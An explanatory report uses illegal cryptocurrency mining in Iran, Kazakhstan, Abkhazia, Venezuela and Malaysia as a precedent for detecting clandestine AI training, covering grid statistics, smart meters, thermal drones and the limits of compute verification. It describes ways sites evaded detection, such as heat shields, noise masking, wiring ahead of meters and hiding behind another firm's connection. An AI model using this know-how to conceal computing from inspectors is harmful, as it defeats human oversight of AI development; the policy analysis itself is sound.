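# Illegal cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for hidden AI computing

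## What is illegal mining, and why compare it with hidden AI computing?

Cryptocurrency mining means running computers that compete to add entries to the ledger of a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin and earn new coins for doing so. Mining is illegal when it lacks a required licence, breaches a ban or uses stolen electricity. Since the late 2010s, authorities in Iran, Kazakhstan, Abkhazia, Venezuela and Malaysia have searched for illegal mining machines in flats, barns and warehouses, largely because of their effect on the power supply.

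Many proposals for limiting AI development assume that somebody could find a large computing site even if its owner wanted to hide it. No inspector has yet had to look for clandestine training, which means training an AI model in secret, in breach of a ban or a duty to declare it. Illegal mining is one of the few real cases in which governments have searched for computing they did not want.

### What a mining machine does

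Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger. About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add a batch of new transactions, called a block. Miners compete by trial and error. A machine combines the waiting transactions with an arbitrary number and runs them through a hash function, which the law firm Baker McKenzie, in a guide to Venezuela's mining rules, defines as an algorithm that turns any block of data into a new string of characters. The result looks random. If it falls below a target that the network sets, the machine wins. If not, the machine changes the number and tries again, trillions of times a second. Failed attempts don't improve a machine's chances of winning later.

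The winner collects a reward in new coins plus fees, and everyone else earns nothing for the electricity they used. *The Need to Criminalize the Possession of Miners in Iran* (Rajaeian and Chegini, 2025) puts the share of losing machines in each round at 99.99%. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines their guesses and splits the winnings according to the computing power each member contributed, so that members earn a small, steady income instead of a large but very rare reward.

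Early miners used home computers, and later graphics cards. Bitcoin miners now use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). An ASIC is a chip, or the machine built around it, that does only one job, in this case computing Bitcoin's hash, so it cannot train an AI model. The computing power devoted to mining is called the hashrate, and anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total from public data. The network makes the puzzle harder as hashrate grows, so that blocks keep arriving at the same pace. As a result, each new machine, wherever it is, slightly reduces what all the others earn.

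### Why cheap power decides the profit

The business fits in one line. Leaving out rent, cooling and the price of the machine, a miner can expect to make each day:

profit = (144 × R × V × h/H) − (24 × P × c)

Here 144 is the number of blocks in a day, R the coins paid per block, V the price of a coin, h the miner's own hashrate and H the whole network's. P is the load, the electric power the machine draws at a given moment, in kilowatts (kW), and c is the price of a kilowatt-hour (kWh). Bitcoin's software fixes R, the market sets V, other miners determine H, and the choice of machine settles h and P, so once miners have a machine, they can only change c. Rajaeian and Chegini call electricity the basic problem of mining.

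Police in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, found 49 machines in a barn with a total load of about 162 kW, according to Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia*. (The outlet printed kilowatt-hours, which measure energy, but the figure only makes sense in kilowatts.) That is about 3.3 kW per machine, a bit more than an electric kettle. Running all year, one such machine uses about 29,000 kWh. This electricity would cost $2,900 at ten US cents per kWh, or $290 at the roughly one cent that Iranians were paying in 2019, according to Finance Magnates' *Iran Legalizes Crypto Mining, Introduces Legal ‘Mechanism’*. A thief pays nothing for electricity, so even an obsolete machine that an honest miner would scrap brings in money.

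Estimates of electricity use per coin are less reliable. The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) cites an estimate from the exchange Crypto.com that companies with efficient equipment use about 155,000 kWh per bitcoin, which is probably well out of date. Rajaeian and Chegini cite 95.58 terawatt-hours for Bitcoin mining in 2023. If that is a yearly total, it comes to roughly 290,000 kWh per coin at the reward then in force, and the reward has since halved. Whichever figure is right, a miner paying ten cents per kWh spends ten times as much on electricity per coin as a miner paying one cent.

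The same arithmetic explains why the machines run day and night. The owner has already paid for the hardware, its share of the rewards shrinks as newer models come online, and it earns nothing while idle. So a mining site, unlike most homes, draws about as much power at four in the morning as at six in the evening. *The Capacity of Iran's Legal System to Prevent the Environmental Impacts* (Zarghani Shiraz, Shirazian and colleagues, 2026) describes the demand as continuous and very high. It adds that demand shifts with the market, because a rising coin price draws in less efficient miners and a falling price drives them out. The load can therefore vary considerably over a year.

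### Three offences under one name

Officials and journalists use "illegal mining" for three different things, often in the same sentence.

The typical offence in Iran is mining without a licence. Miners who pay every electricity bill still break the rules if they don't have one. If the machines are in a house, the miner also pays a subsidised price that the state meant for households, so the public loses money even though nobody has tampered with the meter.

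Abkhazia bans cryptocurrency mining and punishes people who do it. In September 2026, police seized 45 machines, all running on grid power, from a private home in the village of Pakuash. The report by the state news agency Apsnypress, *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026), contains no allegation of theft. A few days later, customs officers seized 19 machines from a house in the town of Ochamchira. Only ten were switched on, according to Apsnypress' *19 аппаратов для добычи криптовалюты изъяли в Очамчыре* (2026), but the officers also took the other nine because the law forbids importing the machines at all.

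Stealing electricity means bypassing a meter or wiring machines straight into a line or transformer. It is a crime whatever the thief does with the power, and in Malaysia it is the main reason a mining site is illegal. One site can involve more than one offence. A barn in Abkhazia with 49 machines broke the ban on mining there and also took its power through an industrial transformer that someone had illegally connected to the grid.

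Grey mining is mining whose legal status is unclear, or that abuses a licence or a power contract, for example when a licensed farm keeps running during hours when its licence does not allow mining.

Each offence leaves different traces. A miner who pays for electricity appears in the utility's billing records as a customer with unusually high and steady use. A miner who steals it appears only as non-technical loss, which is electricity that a utility delivers but does not bill, mostly because of theft or faulty metering. A miner with a private generator may appear in neither. Totals from different countries also measure different things. An Iranian count of illegal machines can include machines whose owners paid for their power, while a Malaysian count of theft cases should not.

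Whether miners steal electricity or pay for it also matters for the comparison with AI. A company training a forbidden model would have little reason to steal electricity, and theft would attract inspectors. It would be more like the household in Pakuash, which paid for its electricity but used it illegally. Evidence about catching illegal miners who pay is therefore more relevant to AI than evidence about catching those who steal.

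### The law in five places

| Jurisdiction | How the law developed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | No supervision before August 2019; licences since then; special power prices and a halt at peak hours | Legal with a licence; a bill with new penalties is still in parliament |
| Kazakhstan | Licensing under a digital assets law in force since April 2023 | Legal with a licence; grid power comes through a state trading platform |
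| Abkhazia | A run of temporary bans | Ban on imports and use until the end of 2026 |
| Venezuela | Licences and a compulsory state pool from September 2020; disconnection from the grid from 2024 | Reportedly under a new ban since May 2026 |
| Malaysia | No general ban on mining | Legal if the miner buys power properly; stealing power is a crime |

Iran's case is the most extensively documented. In August 2019 the cabinet recognised mining as an industry for the first time and told the industry ministry to write rules for miners, who until then had worked without supervision, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *State Document Reveals Details of Iran’s Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations*. The state stood to gain from this because licensed miners must sell their coins to the central bank, which uses them to pay for imports, according to the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, cited by Rajaeian and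 Chegini.

A licensed miner needs a permit from the industry ministry, the ministry's permission to import machines, and the national standards body's approval of the machines, and must cut operations by half in summer, according to Eghtesad Online's *New Rules for Cryptomining*. Licensed miners pay the price Iran charges for exported power. The government soon reduced this price, and the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the reduction at 47% by the summer of 2020. Zarghani Shiraz and colleagues write that in the winter of 2020–21 the energy ministry confirmed the export price, halved it for off-peak hours and banned mining at peak hours.

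The licence conditions raised c in the profit equation and reduced running hours. An unlicensed miner with a household connection paid the subsidised price and ran all day. Rules meant to bring miners into the open therefore gave them an ongoing reason to stay hidden.

Iran's parliament has approved Article 1 of a bill that would penalise unlicensed cryptocurrency mining, according to Prime's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026), a Russian agency dispatch of 2 December. The bill would amend an existing law on the illegal use of water, electricity, telephone, sewerage and gas. Under Article 1, anyone who uses electricity, gas or other fuel for mining without authorisation would pay damages of two to four times the value of what they consumed and lose the equipment to the state. Repeat offenders could go to prison. These penalties are still a proposal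 as of early December 2026, although the dispatch's headline announces that Iran has made unlicensed mining illegal. Parliament has to pass the rest of the bill, and the Guardian Council, the body of clerics and jurists that vets Iranian legislation, then has to accept it.

Iranian lawyers disagree about whether the country needs such a statute. Rajaeian and Chegini, writing in 2025, complain that the legislature had passed no law on mining, and they want possession of the machines made a crime. Zarghani Shiraz and colleagues think the state already has the powers it needs but fails to coordinate the bodies that license miners, supply electricity, set its price and check the data. The record at least partly supports the second view. The Middle East Institute notes that Iran seized 45,000 unregistered machines in one early crackdown, when it had no mining statute.

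Venezuela moved from promoting cryptocurrency mining to banning it. Rules issued in September 2020 required a licence from the national crypto regulator, SUNACRIP, to use, import or sell mining machines or to host them for others. According to Baker McKenzie, the rules also set up a national mining pool and threatened sanctions against anyone who mined outside it. On paper this was unusually strong oversight. The pool's server could identify each miner's connection and count the work each one contributed, so the regulator would have seen the computing directly instead of inferring it from power bills. But the regulator fell into disarray, and several of its executives were arrested in a corruption scandal around the state oil company. In 2024 the energy ministry announced that it would cut every mining farm off the national grid. Knobloch, in *Venezuela wants to disconnect all crypto mining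 farms from the power grid*, reports that the announcement came hours after a raid in the city of Maracay seized 2,304 ASICs. At about 3 kW each, those machines would have drawn about 7 megawatts (MW; 1 MW is 1,000 kW). The 2024 plan covered only farms on the national grid, but the ban of May 2026 reportedly goes further.

Abkhazia's current ban on cryptocurrency mining lapses at the end of December 2026 unless the authorities renew it. They were still enforcing it in its last weeks. On 30 November, Caucasian Knot's *Незаконная майнинг-ферма найдена в квартире жителя Ткуарчалы* reported that a raid on a flat had found three working machines.

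### What the comparison can show

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, lists "compute is detectable" among five reasons for building AI verification around computing power. According to the brief, large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, often in big clusters and data centres, which makes computing power "easier to monitor than AI inputs like data and algorithms". The other four reasons are that advanced AI requires computing power, that states can restrict access to it, that inspectors can measure it, and that few companies make or own it. The Board estimates that one firm, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

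The claim about detection is fairly weak because it only makes a comparison with algorithms, and almost anything is easier to monitor than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. It doesn't establish how many hidden sites a determined government would find, how long that would take, or what would happen next. The Board acknowledges some of the gaps, warning that smugglers can divert chips and that developers can rent capacity in another country. It also points out that tamper-detecting power meters fitted to AI hardware could report energy use but not what the hardware was computing. An ordinary electricity meter outside a warehouse has the same limitation.

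Illegal mining cases can fill in part of this. They can show whether power readings, customs records or neighbours led inspectors to sites. Iran's deputy energy minister told the Fars news agency in 2026 that the authorities routinely pay for tips, according to The National. The cases can also show what officials did once they knew about sites. Some raided them, some ignored them, and some had a stake in the machines. Finally, the cases can show how operators reacted when a government began serious enforcement.

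The share of sites that nobody found is much harder to establish. Seizure records cover only the sites that were found, so any capture rate depends on a guess at the total. Mining and AI training also differ in scale. Three ASICs in a flat earn their owner money because each machine has its own chance of earning a reward, but three AI chips will not train an advanced model. The smallest mining sites are therefore much harder to find than anything a treaty inspector would need to look for, and a government that missed thousands of them might still notice one large training site.

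However, hidden AI computing could be harder to find than illegal mining because of who is searching. In all five places, the authorities were searching territory where they had their own police and could demand records from the power company. Under a treaty, the party with the hidden site may be a government, which would control the meters and police that inspectors need.

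## What did mining look like on a national grid?

A power grid stores very little electricity, so its operator has to match supply to demand from minute to minute and keeps records of both. Over a year the books must balance:

generation + imports − exports = billed sales + technical losses + non-technical losses

Technical losses are the energy that wires and transformers turn into heat, which engineers can estimate from the length, voltage and condition of the lines. Non-technical losses are all other losses. The operator measures the total supply at power stations and borders, so it includes all the power that miners take from the grid, paid for or not.

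A utility with good meters can look for mining in its non-technical losses, but this only detects miners who steal electricity. It can also compare the country's total electricity use with what it would normally have been, and attribute the excess to mining. Because miners run day and night, dividing the annual excess by the 8,760 hours in a year gives their average load. Officials in Kazakhstan, Abkhazia and Iran have mostly used this second method.

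Neither method shows where the mining takes place. An excess of 1,000 MW looks the same in the national total whether it comes from ten large halls or from 300,000 machines in flats and barns.

### Kazakhstan in autumn 2021

On 30 September 2021 Kazakhstan's energy minister, Magzum Mirzagaliyev, said that electricity use had grown by 7% in a year and attributed the increase to mining data centres (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *In the next five years, new stations with gas generation*). Use normally grew by about 2% a year, he said in remarks reported by bne IntelliNews. Many miners had just moved to Kazakhstan from China, which banned mining that summer. In October the national grid operator, KEGOC (2021), reported that miners were drawing over 1,000 MW.

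Annual electricity use provides a rough check. Kazakhstan used 113.89 billion kWh in 2021, 6.1% more than in 2020, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Amendments in the field of electric power industry, construction of generating plants* (2022). With ordinary growth of 2%, it would have used about 109.5 billion kWh. The excess of 4.4 billion kWh averages 500 MW over the year, which fits a load that was small in January and reached about 1,000 MW by December. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 2%. If ordinary growth had been 3%, perhaps because businesses were recovering from the pandemic, the excess would average 380 MW.

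Peak demand points to a somewhat higher figure. At the busiest hours, the country was using 1,500 MW more than a year earlier, according to *Test of strentgth* (2021), an account of that autumn in the energy trade publication QazaqGreen. Normal growth would explain less than 300 MW of this, leaving more than 1,200 MW that mining could account for.

The miners' lobby group, the Blockchain and Data Center Industry Association, thought Kazakhstan hosted up to 250,000 machines, bne IntelliNews reported. At the 2.5–3 kW per machine that the energy ministry assumed, that many would draw 625–750 MW before cooling. Cambridge University estimated that Kazakhstan's share of Bitcoin's hashrate rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to over 18%. These estimates, both from outside the power sector, show that the boom was real and that KEGOC's figure was roughly the right size.

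Much of this mining was legal, however. In November, KEGOC's *Regarding the current situation in the Unified Power System of Kazakhstan* (2021) estimated that registered miners drew about 600 MW and grey miners 300–400 MW. QazaqGreen put the grey share higher, at about half. KEGOC did not explain how it split the total. If it took the registered load from contracts and subtracted it from the total, any error in the total would fall entirely on the grey estimate. If the total were 200 MW too high, for example, the true grey load would be 100–200 MW rather than 300–400 MW.

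The grey miners alone would hardly have stood out. Their 300–400 MW was 2–2.7% of the evening peak on 10 November, or about one ordinary year's growth. The national total looked abnormal because many registered miners had arrived at the same time. A country with no legal mining boom could probably have absorbed a hidden load of that size without the grid operator questioning it.

Plant failures also contributed to Kazakhstan's power shortage. On 14 October two 500 MW generating units failed within hours of each other, and a boiler failure at a third plant removed another 150 MW. The total loss of over 1,000 MW was about as large as the entire mining load. KEGOC began rationing power the next day, though Forkast's *Kazakhstan power shortages continue as crypto miners scramble for solutions* notes that it was unclear whether this affected miners.

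KEGOC reported that consumption at the evening peak on 10 November was 14,838 MW and generation was 14,265 MW, so the country drew the missing 573 MW from Russia. Emergency repairs had taken 1,150 MW out of service. Running those plants at full capacity would have covered the shortfall, and so would switching off every miner. This ignores the limited capacity of the lines carrying power from the north to the south, where the shortage was worst. The repairs were partly due to neglect. One 500 MW unit had run for 25,968 hours without maintenance, nearly three years of continuous operation, against a standard of 6,570 hours.

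KEGOC also blamed some local power cuts that month on suppliers who had failed to buy electricity in time, although a plant at Zhambyl had plenty in reserve. Blackouts are therefore poor evidence of mining. The growth in consumption is better evidence, because power station failures don't increase consumption.

### A mining farm on a 0.3 MW connection

Regional figures narrowed the search very little, because consumption grew much faster than normal in all three zones of the grid, and each zone covers a huge area. According to QazaqGreen, consumption in the first nine months of 2021 rose by 11.8% in the southern zone, 6.6% in the west and 5.8% in the north, which made the south the obvious place to start.

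On 18 November 2021, state energy inspectors found containers of mining equipment near the 500-kilovolt TsGPP substation. KEGOC (2021) said the containers belonged to Genesis Energy qazaqstan and stood on the premises of Alageum Electric Astana, a company that maintains transformers. Genesis was a "sub-consumer", meaning it drew its power through Alageum's connection. Alageum had obtained that connection in 2007 with a declared capacity of 0.3 MW, enough for about 90 machines.

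KEGOC did not disclose how much power the containers drew. If they drew no more than 0.3 MW, the connection would have looked like what it was on paper, an industrial supply to an industrial firm. Their demand would also have been about one part in 50,000 of the national total, far too little to notice.

KEGOC added that Kazakh law gave it no right to inspect businesses, including to look for grey mining farms. It also had few customer records to search, because households buy their electricity from regional companies that KEGOC does not own. As the organisation best able to estimate how much mining there was, it offered to help the authorities that had the power to inspect.

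Those authorities were slow. In late 2021 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the government to identify grey miners faster, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*. He ordered further checks in February 2022. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan (2022) reported that on 28 March, six months after Mirzagaliyev announced the 7% rise, the energy ministry was still identifying miners.

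Meanwhile the government could only restrict the miners it knew about, and a sub-consumer behind somebody else's meter was much harder to cut off than a known company. The ministry drew up limits of 1 MW for a new farm and 100 MW for all new farms together, and new rules made miners the first to be disconnected in a shortage. The industry association objected that the state should pursue illegal miners instead of companies that paid taxes. Didar Bekbauov, co-founder of the mining company Xive, told Forkast in October that one of its farms had been without grid power for three weeks, which had stopped almost half of the company's operations.

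### Abkhazia's stress test

Abkhazia is small enough for mining to make a large difference to its total electricity use. JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia* reports that yearly use has grown from 2 to 3 billion kWh since 2019 (the article gives the unit as megawatts, which cannot be right). The extra billion kWh a year is an average load of 114 MW. JAMnews elsewhere attributes a 50% rise in consumption to illegal mining, which would be the entire increase.

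Abkhaz officials give a much lower figure. Dzhansukh Nanba, then energy minister, said in November 2024 that a "stress test" by the state utility, Chernomorenergo, had put mining at 40–45 MW, according to Alper's *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down 'All Large Crypto Mining Farms'*, which cites the Russian outlet EADaily. Neither Nanba nor the utility seems to have explained publicly what the test involved. The utility may have measured demand at hours when households use little electricity, but this would also count water pumps, refrigerators and heaters that people leave on.

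During the shortage that followed, the head of Chernomorenergo said that mining consumed 350 million kWh, more than half of the electricity deficit, JAMnews reported. He apparently gave no period. The figure was most likely calculated from the same utility's stress test, because the lower end of the test result, 40 MW, multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year is 350.4 million kWh. The two figures should therefore count as one estimate, made by an undisclosed method.

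The calculation also assumes that the machines run continuously. In December 2024 most of Abkhazia had power for under five hours a day, so miners on the public grid must have used less electricity than the calculation implies.

Even if the utility's figure of 350 million kWh is accurate, mining would account for only about a third of the growth since 2019. Some miners may have left before the test, but other causes must account for much of the rest. Inal Khashig, an editor at JAMnews, wrote that mining "steals" nine hours of the republic's consumption every day. If yearly use is 3 billion kWh, the utility's figure equals less than three hours a day.

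Heating can also explain high electricity use. In JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*, a Sukhumi miner said that his machine drew 3.5 kW, no more than an oil heater, and that he had left one of his heaters off to compensate. If so, the machine added no load to the grid during the hours when the heater would have been on. But mining machines keep running in summer, when heaters are off, so consumption on warm nights would be a better guide to mining than consumption in January. Abkhazia used an average of 11 million kWh a day in January 2023, and more in February as the weather got colder, according to JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia* (2023).

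Mikhail Logua, who then ran Chernomorenergo, said that electricity consumption stayed as high during the pandemic shutdown as it had been the year before, and he concluded that mining was the reason, according to IWPR's *Cryptocurrency Threatens Abkhazia’s Energy Access*. This is suggestive, but households also use more electricity when people are stuck at home, especially if they don't pay for it, and most Abkhaz residents didn't.

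Poor billing makes the calculation unreliable. The utility had collected payment for only 37% of household electricity as of October 2025, according to OC Media's *Will Abkhazia be able to avoid an energy collapse this winter?*. Nanba put network losses at 25–27% for 2024 and said they were nearly enough to cover the deficit. On 3 billion kWh a year, such losses would be at least 750 million kWh, twice the utility's figure for mining. The two may overlap, because power that miners steal can be recorded as a loss. The 3 billion total is also uncertain, since OC Media gives daily consumption as 4–4.5 million kWh, about half of what that total implies.

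More recent evidence suggests that ordinary waste was a large part of the problem. In October 2026 Apsnypress reported that Chernomorenergo's new meters had cut the load on the network by 30–40%, and that voltage in rebuilt areas had risen from 140–160 volts to the normal 200–220. The report does not mention mining. Miners drawing 40 MW, the level in the stress test, would make up 12% of Abkhazia's average yearly load, too little to explain a drop that size across the republic. Residents probably used less electricity once they began to receive accurate bills. Some of them may have been miners, so the figure does not separate mining from ordinary waste, and the utility has an interest in advertising its meters.

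Low water at the Ingur hydropower plant, which Abkhazia shares with Georgia, also causes shortages. Avdaliani (2025), in *Occupied Abkhazia Faces Electricity Crisis*, attributes that winter's crisis to low water and says mining made it worse. In July 2026 a failure at the same plant blacked out all of Abkhazia, according to Interfax's *Вся территория Абхазии обесточена из-за аварии на ГЭС* (2026). Energy experts whom JAMnews consulted expected winter shortages to continue even if mining ended completely.

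### Who gains from blaming miners?

The officials who estimate how much power mining uses usually also have to explain the power cuts, and a large estimate lets them blame criminals instead of the ministry. KEGOC's figure is more credible than most because the company blamed power plant failures as well as mining. In Abkhazia, officials also have a reason to keep estimates low. Nanba used his estimate of 40–45 MW to argue that no large farms were left, while critics accused officials of knowing where the large farms were and leaving them alone.

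Iran has the longest record of such claims. In June 2019 Tavanir, the state power company, blamed miners for a 7% increase in electricity use, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran’s cryptocurrency miners are feeling the heat this summer*. Babak Nazari, a miner, replied that the country had a long-standing electricity problem and that mining was "an easy target". Others with no obvious interest in mining agreed with him. *Bitcoin*, a Middle East Institute analysis by Sexton and Sudetic (2021), says the government blamed miners rather than take responsibility for underinvestment and mismanagement. Eurasia Review's *What Is Behind Iran’s Blackouts?* cites Iranian officials and experts who thought lack of investment was the main cause.

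Official estimates of how much power miners use in Iran vary widely. The Middle East Forum's *Will Bitcoin Mining Bring Iran Down?* reports that in 2021 the energy minister, Reza Ardakanian, told an Iranian newspaper in a single sentence that miners had consumed 300 MW and that global studies put mining at 10% of Iranian generation. Ten per cent would be several thousand megawatts.

By July 2025 Tavanir's figure for mining was nearly 2,000 MW. Mohammad Allahdad, a deputy director, described this as 5% of consumption but up to 20% of the power deficit, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). The second percentage is larger only because the deficit is smaller than total consumption. By the same measure, air conditioning would probably account for more than the entire deficit. Mining's share also depends on which estimate of the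 deficit is used. Allahdad's numbers imply a deficit of about 10,000 MW, but the research group Iran Open Data put it at 25,000 MW that spring, according to Global Voices' *Iran faces twin crises* (2025). Using that estimate, mining's share would be 8%.

Tavanir's best evidence of illegal mining came from an internet outage. When Iran lost its connection during the 2025 conflict with Israel, national electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW, and the company attributed the fall to illegal machines going offline. This makes sense, because miners earn nothing when they cannot reach the Bitcoin network. But a war also closes offices and factories, which also lowers demand, and Tavanir seems to have attributed the whole drop to mining.

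An independent estimate is far lower. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, had Iran at about 9 exahashes per second (EH/s) at the start of 2026, according to ForkLog. One exahash is a million trillion guesses, so Iran was making nine million trillion a second. CryptoRank describes machines that use more than 25 joules per trillion guesses as old ones, on their way out. At 25 joules, Iran's miners would draw:

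9,000,000 trillion guesses per second × 25 joules per trillion = 225 MW

Iranian miners probably use older equipment than that, but their machines would have to use about 222 joules per trillion guesses to reach 2,000 MW, more than twice what a common model from 2016 used. The dates differ by several months, and the hashrate estimate may well be too low, since illegal miners have good reason to disguise where they connect from and some may mine other coins. Even so, the gap is large enough that Tavanir's figure is hard to accept without seeing how the company calculated it.

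Venezuela offers less evidence of mining's load on the grid. Its regulators first halted mining in March 2023 after opening a corruption investigation, not because anyone had measured such a load, according to Yapur and Itriago Acosta in *With a Ban on Crypto Mining, Venezuela Is Killing an Industry*. When the government moved against miners again in 2024, it blamed the power crisis on sabotage, while experts blamed poor maintenance and investment, Unlock Blockchain reported. The pro-Bitcoin site Blocktrainer writes that many observers saw corruption behind the outages.

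Events in Iran in 2026 come closest to a test of whether mining causes the country's blackouts. Hashrate Index's estimate of Iran's hashrate fell from 9 to about 2 EH/s within a few months, amid a new regional conflict. In June, The National reported, officials were still telling the public that illegal mining burdened the grid. *Iran's Power Plant Crisis Exposes Years of Neglect* (Hakam, 2026), an article on an opposition-leaning site, reports that the power cuts were back by December and blames ageing plants and failed investment. If the fall in hashrate was real, it did not end the blackouts, though miners may have returned by December and the conflict may have damaged the power supply.

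## How were individual mining sites found?

National electricity totals don't show where mining machines are, so a utility has to repeat the calculation for smaller and smaller parts of the grid, or someone has to notice a building that houses them. Malaysia is the best-documented case of both methods.

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), caught 13,827 premises stealing electricity for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025). Energy minister Fadillah Yusof gave the figure in a parliamentary reply and put the losses at 4.57 billion ringgit (RM), or about $1.1 billion. The count is consistent with The Star's *Power theft soars 300% as illegal mining booms*, in which TNB reported 610 cases in 2018, 2,397 in 2024 and an average of 2,303 a year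 from 2020 to 2024. That average leaves about 2,300 cases for the first eight months of 2025.

Fadillah's total for the losses is harder to accept, because the crypto news site Brave New Coin lists earlier TNB figures for 2020 to 2023 that add up to only RM338 million. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports a deputy energy minister's estimate of RM700 million a year, which is close to Fadillah's total, but both may come from the same calculation.

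The dispute matters because the losses suggest how long sites ran before TNB found them. Most sites were small. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that police and TNB seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. At 3.3 kW each, 25 machines draw about 80 kW. If power is worth RM0.50 per kWh (an assumption), they use about RM30,000 of it a month. Fadillah's total averages RM330,000 per site, which would mean 11 months of theft. The older figures average about RM37,000 per site, which would mean little more than a month.

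A recent case in the state of Johor fits the shorter estimate. In July 2026 police raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). By then the suspects had reportedly mined coins worth at least 25,200 Singapore dollars, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

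### A gap under one transformer

A distribution transformer lowers the voltage of the power that a group of nearby homes and shops uses. TNB has put meters on some of these transformers in a pilot project, so it can balance the books for one neighbourhood:

stolen power = transformer reading − sum of customers' readings − expected losses in the wires

Suppose 200 homes together draw 200 kW and the wires lose 10 kW. If a shop on the same transformer steals power for 25 machines, the transformer's reading rises from 210 kW to 290 kW, while the customers' meters still add up to 200 kW. One machine would add only about 3 kW, and an engineer who had slightly misjudged the wire losses would miss it.

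*Smart Meter Data Analysis for Power Theft Detection* (Nikovski, Wang and colleagues, 2013) concluded that smart meters take readings too rarely to establish theft with complete certainty, but that a statistical model of wire losses can still estimate it accurately. *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024) points to practical problems: every customer needs a smart meter, and the meters' clocks have to agree.

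A thief can also use a separate transformer. The Abkhaz barn with 49 machines had its own illegal one, so a meter on the neighbours' transformer would probably have shown nothing unusual. Such a meter also wouldn't reveal a miner who paid for the electricity, because the customers' readings would then include the machines' consumption.

TNB also monitors individual customers through smart meters, which send in daily readings by radio. Staff look for odd patterns and signs of tampering. But if a miner wires the machines in ahead of the meter, their power use isn't recorded and the readings look like those of an ordinary house.

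By 2025 TNB had installed 5.56 million smart meters, according to Bernama's *DTM AND SMART METERS HELP UNCOVER MORE ELECTRICITY THEFT* (2026). Fadillah told parliament that the authorities had detected 5,133 thefts among customers with smart meters since 2021. The annual count rose from 379 in the first year to 1,900 in the last. He credited the technology, though the count would also rise because more customers had the meters.

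Few of these cases could have involved mining farms of the usual size. The losses came to RM41 million, or about RM8,000 per case, and a farm with 25 machines would use that much electricity in roughly eight days. TNB seems unlikely to have caught miners that quickly, so most of the offenders were probably ordinary customers trying to lower their bills.

DAP, a party in the ruling coalition, thinks TNB is too slow to use the data it already has. Its statement *Government should ensure TNB acts within hours to combat electricity theft* cites a landlord who was billed RM1.1 million because of a tenant's mining. The criticism is fair if the smart meter recorded the power. But The Star attributes similar bills in the state of Perak to illegal connections, and if those bypassed the meters, TNB could only have worked out the bills afterwards.

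### Names, heat and noise

TNB keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspicious premises and uses it to decide where to send inspectors. The database can cover sites of any size, and insulation or soundproofing does not protect miners already listed in it.

False names help miners hide their identities. The Star reports that in January 2025, 45 property owners faced RM8.5 million in charges after tenants allegedly stole their identities to mine. Some landlords also leave the electricity account in their own name, so the records name the landlord instead of the tenant. Malaysia's power regulator told owners to be careful about whom they rent to and to keep an eye on what tenants do (Energy Commission, 2022).

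Drones with heat cameras can find a building that no database lists. Mining machines turn practically all their electricity into heat, so 25 of them warm a shop as much as forty 2 kW heaters running constantly. *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes drones flying over rows of shops and abandoned houses. Heat is a good clue when a building should be empty, but not when it houses a business that is normally hot, such as a bakery.

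Miners install heat shields to hide from officials' thermal drones. A shield can keep a roof or wall cool, but the heat still has to leave the building, usually as warm air. Officials don't seem to have published the smallest load their drones can detect. A single machine gives off only about as much heat as a large domestic heater, so its heat would be hard to distinguish from normal use.

Police also carry handheld devices. Bloomberg describes them as sensors for irregular power use, while Fadillah mentioned only "thermal handheld devices", which may be heat cameras. Either way, an officer must already be near the building to use them. According to an article on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, transformer meters produce a list of streets, drones fly over them at night, and teams then walk them with handheld sensors. This is plausible, but it comes from the crypto press, not from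 TNB.

Neighbours could hear mining machines without any equipment. Some miners played recordings of nature sounds to cover the noise, and residents complained to the authorities about strange bird noises. TNB counted 1,699 complaints about cryptocurrency from 2020 to 2024, or about 340 a year (The Star mistakenly says 340 a month). It recorded about 11,500 mining thefts in the same period, so even if every complaint had led to a different site, complaints would account for only about 15% of them. The count may leave out neighbours who called the police instead.

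The 5,133 smart-meter cases and 1,699 complaints add up to 6,832, which is only about half of the 13,827 premises even if every one was a separate mining site. TNB must have found the others in other ways, such as routine inspections, the database or transformer meters. The periods differ slightly, and TNB has not broken the total down by method, but the newest technology probably found fewer sites than the publicity suggests.

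### How accurate are the algorithms?

Sending technicians to check a meter is expensive (*The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence*, 2016), so utilities want software that picks the right customers to inspect. Most studies look for electricity theft in general.

Coma-Puig and Carmona (2020), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection*, describe a system they helped build for a utility with over a million customers in one Spanish region. The utility's records included about 10,500 cases of non-technical loss and almost 300,000 in which technicians found nothing wrong, a hit rate of about 3%. The software uses decision trees to rank customers by how much unbilled energy a visit would recover, based on their consumption, similar customers' consumption and the results of past visits.

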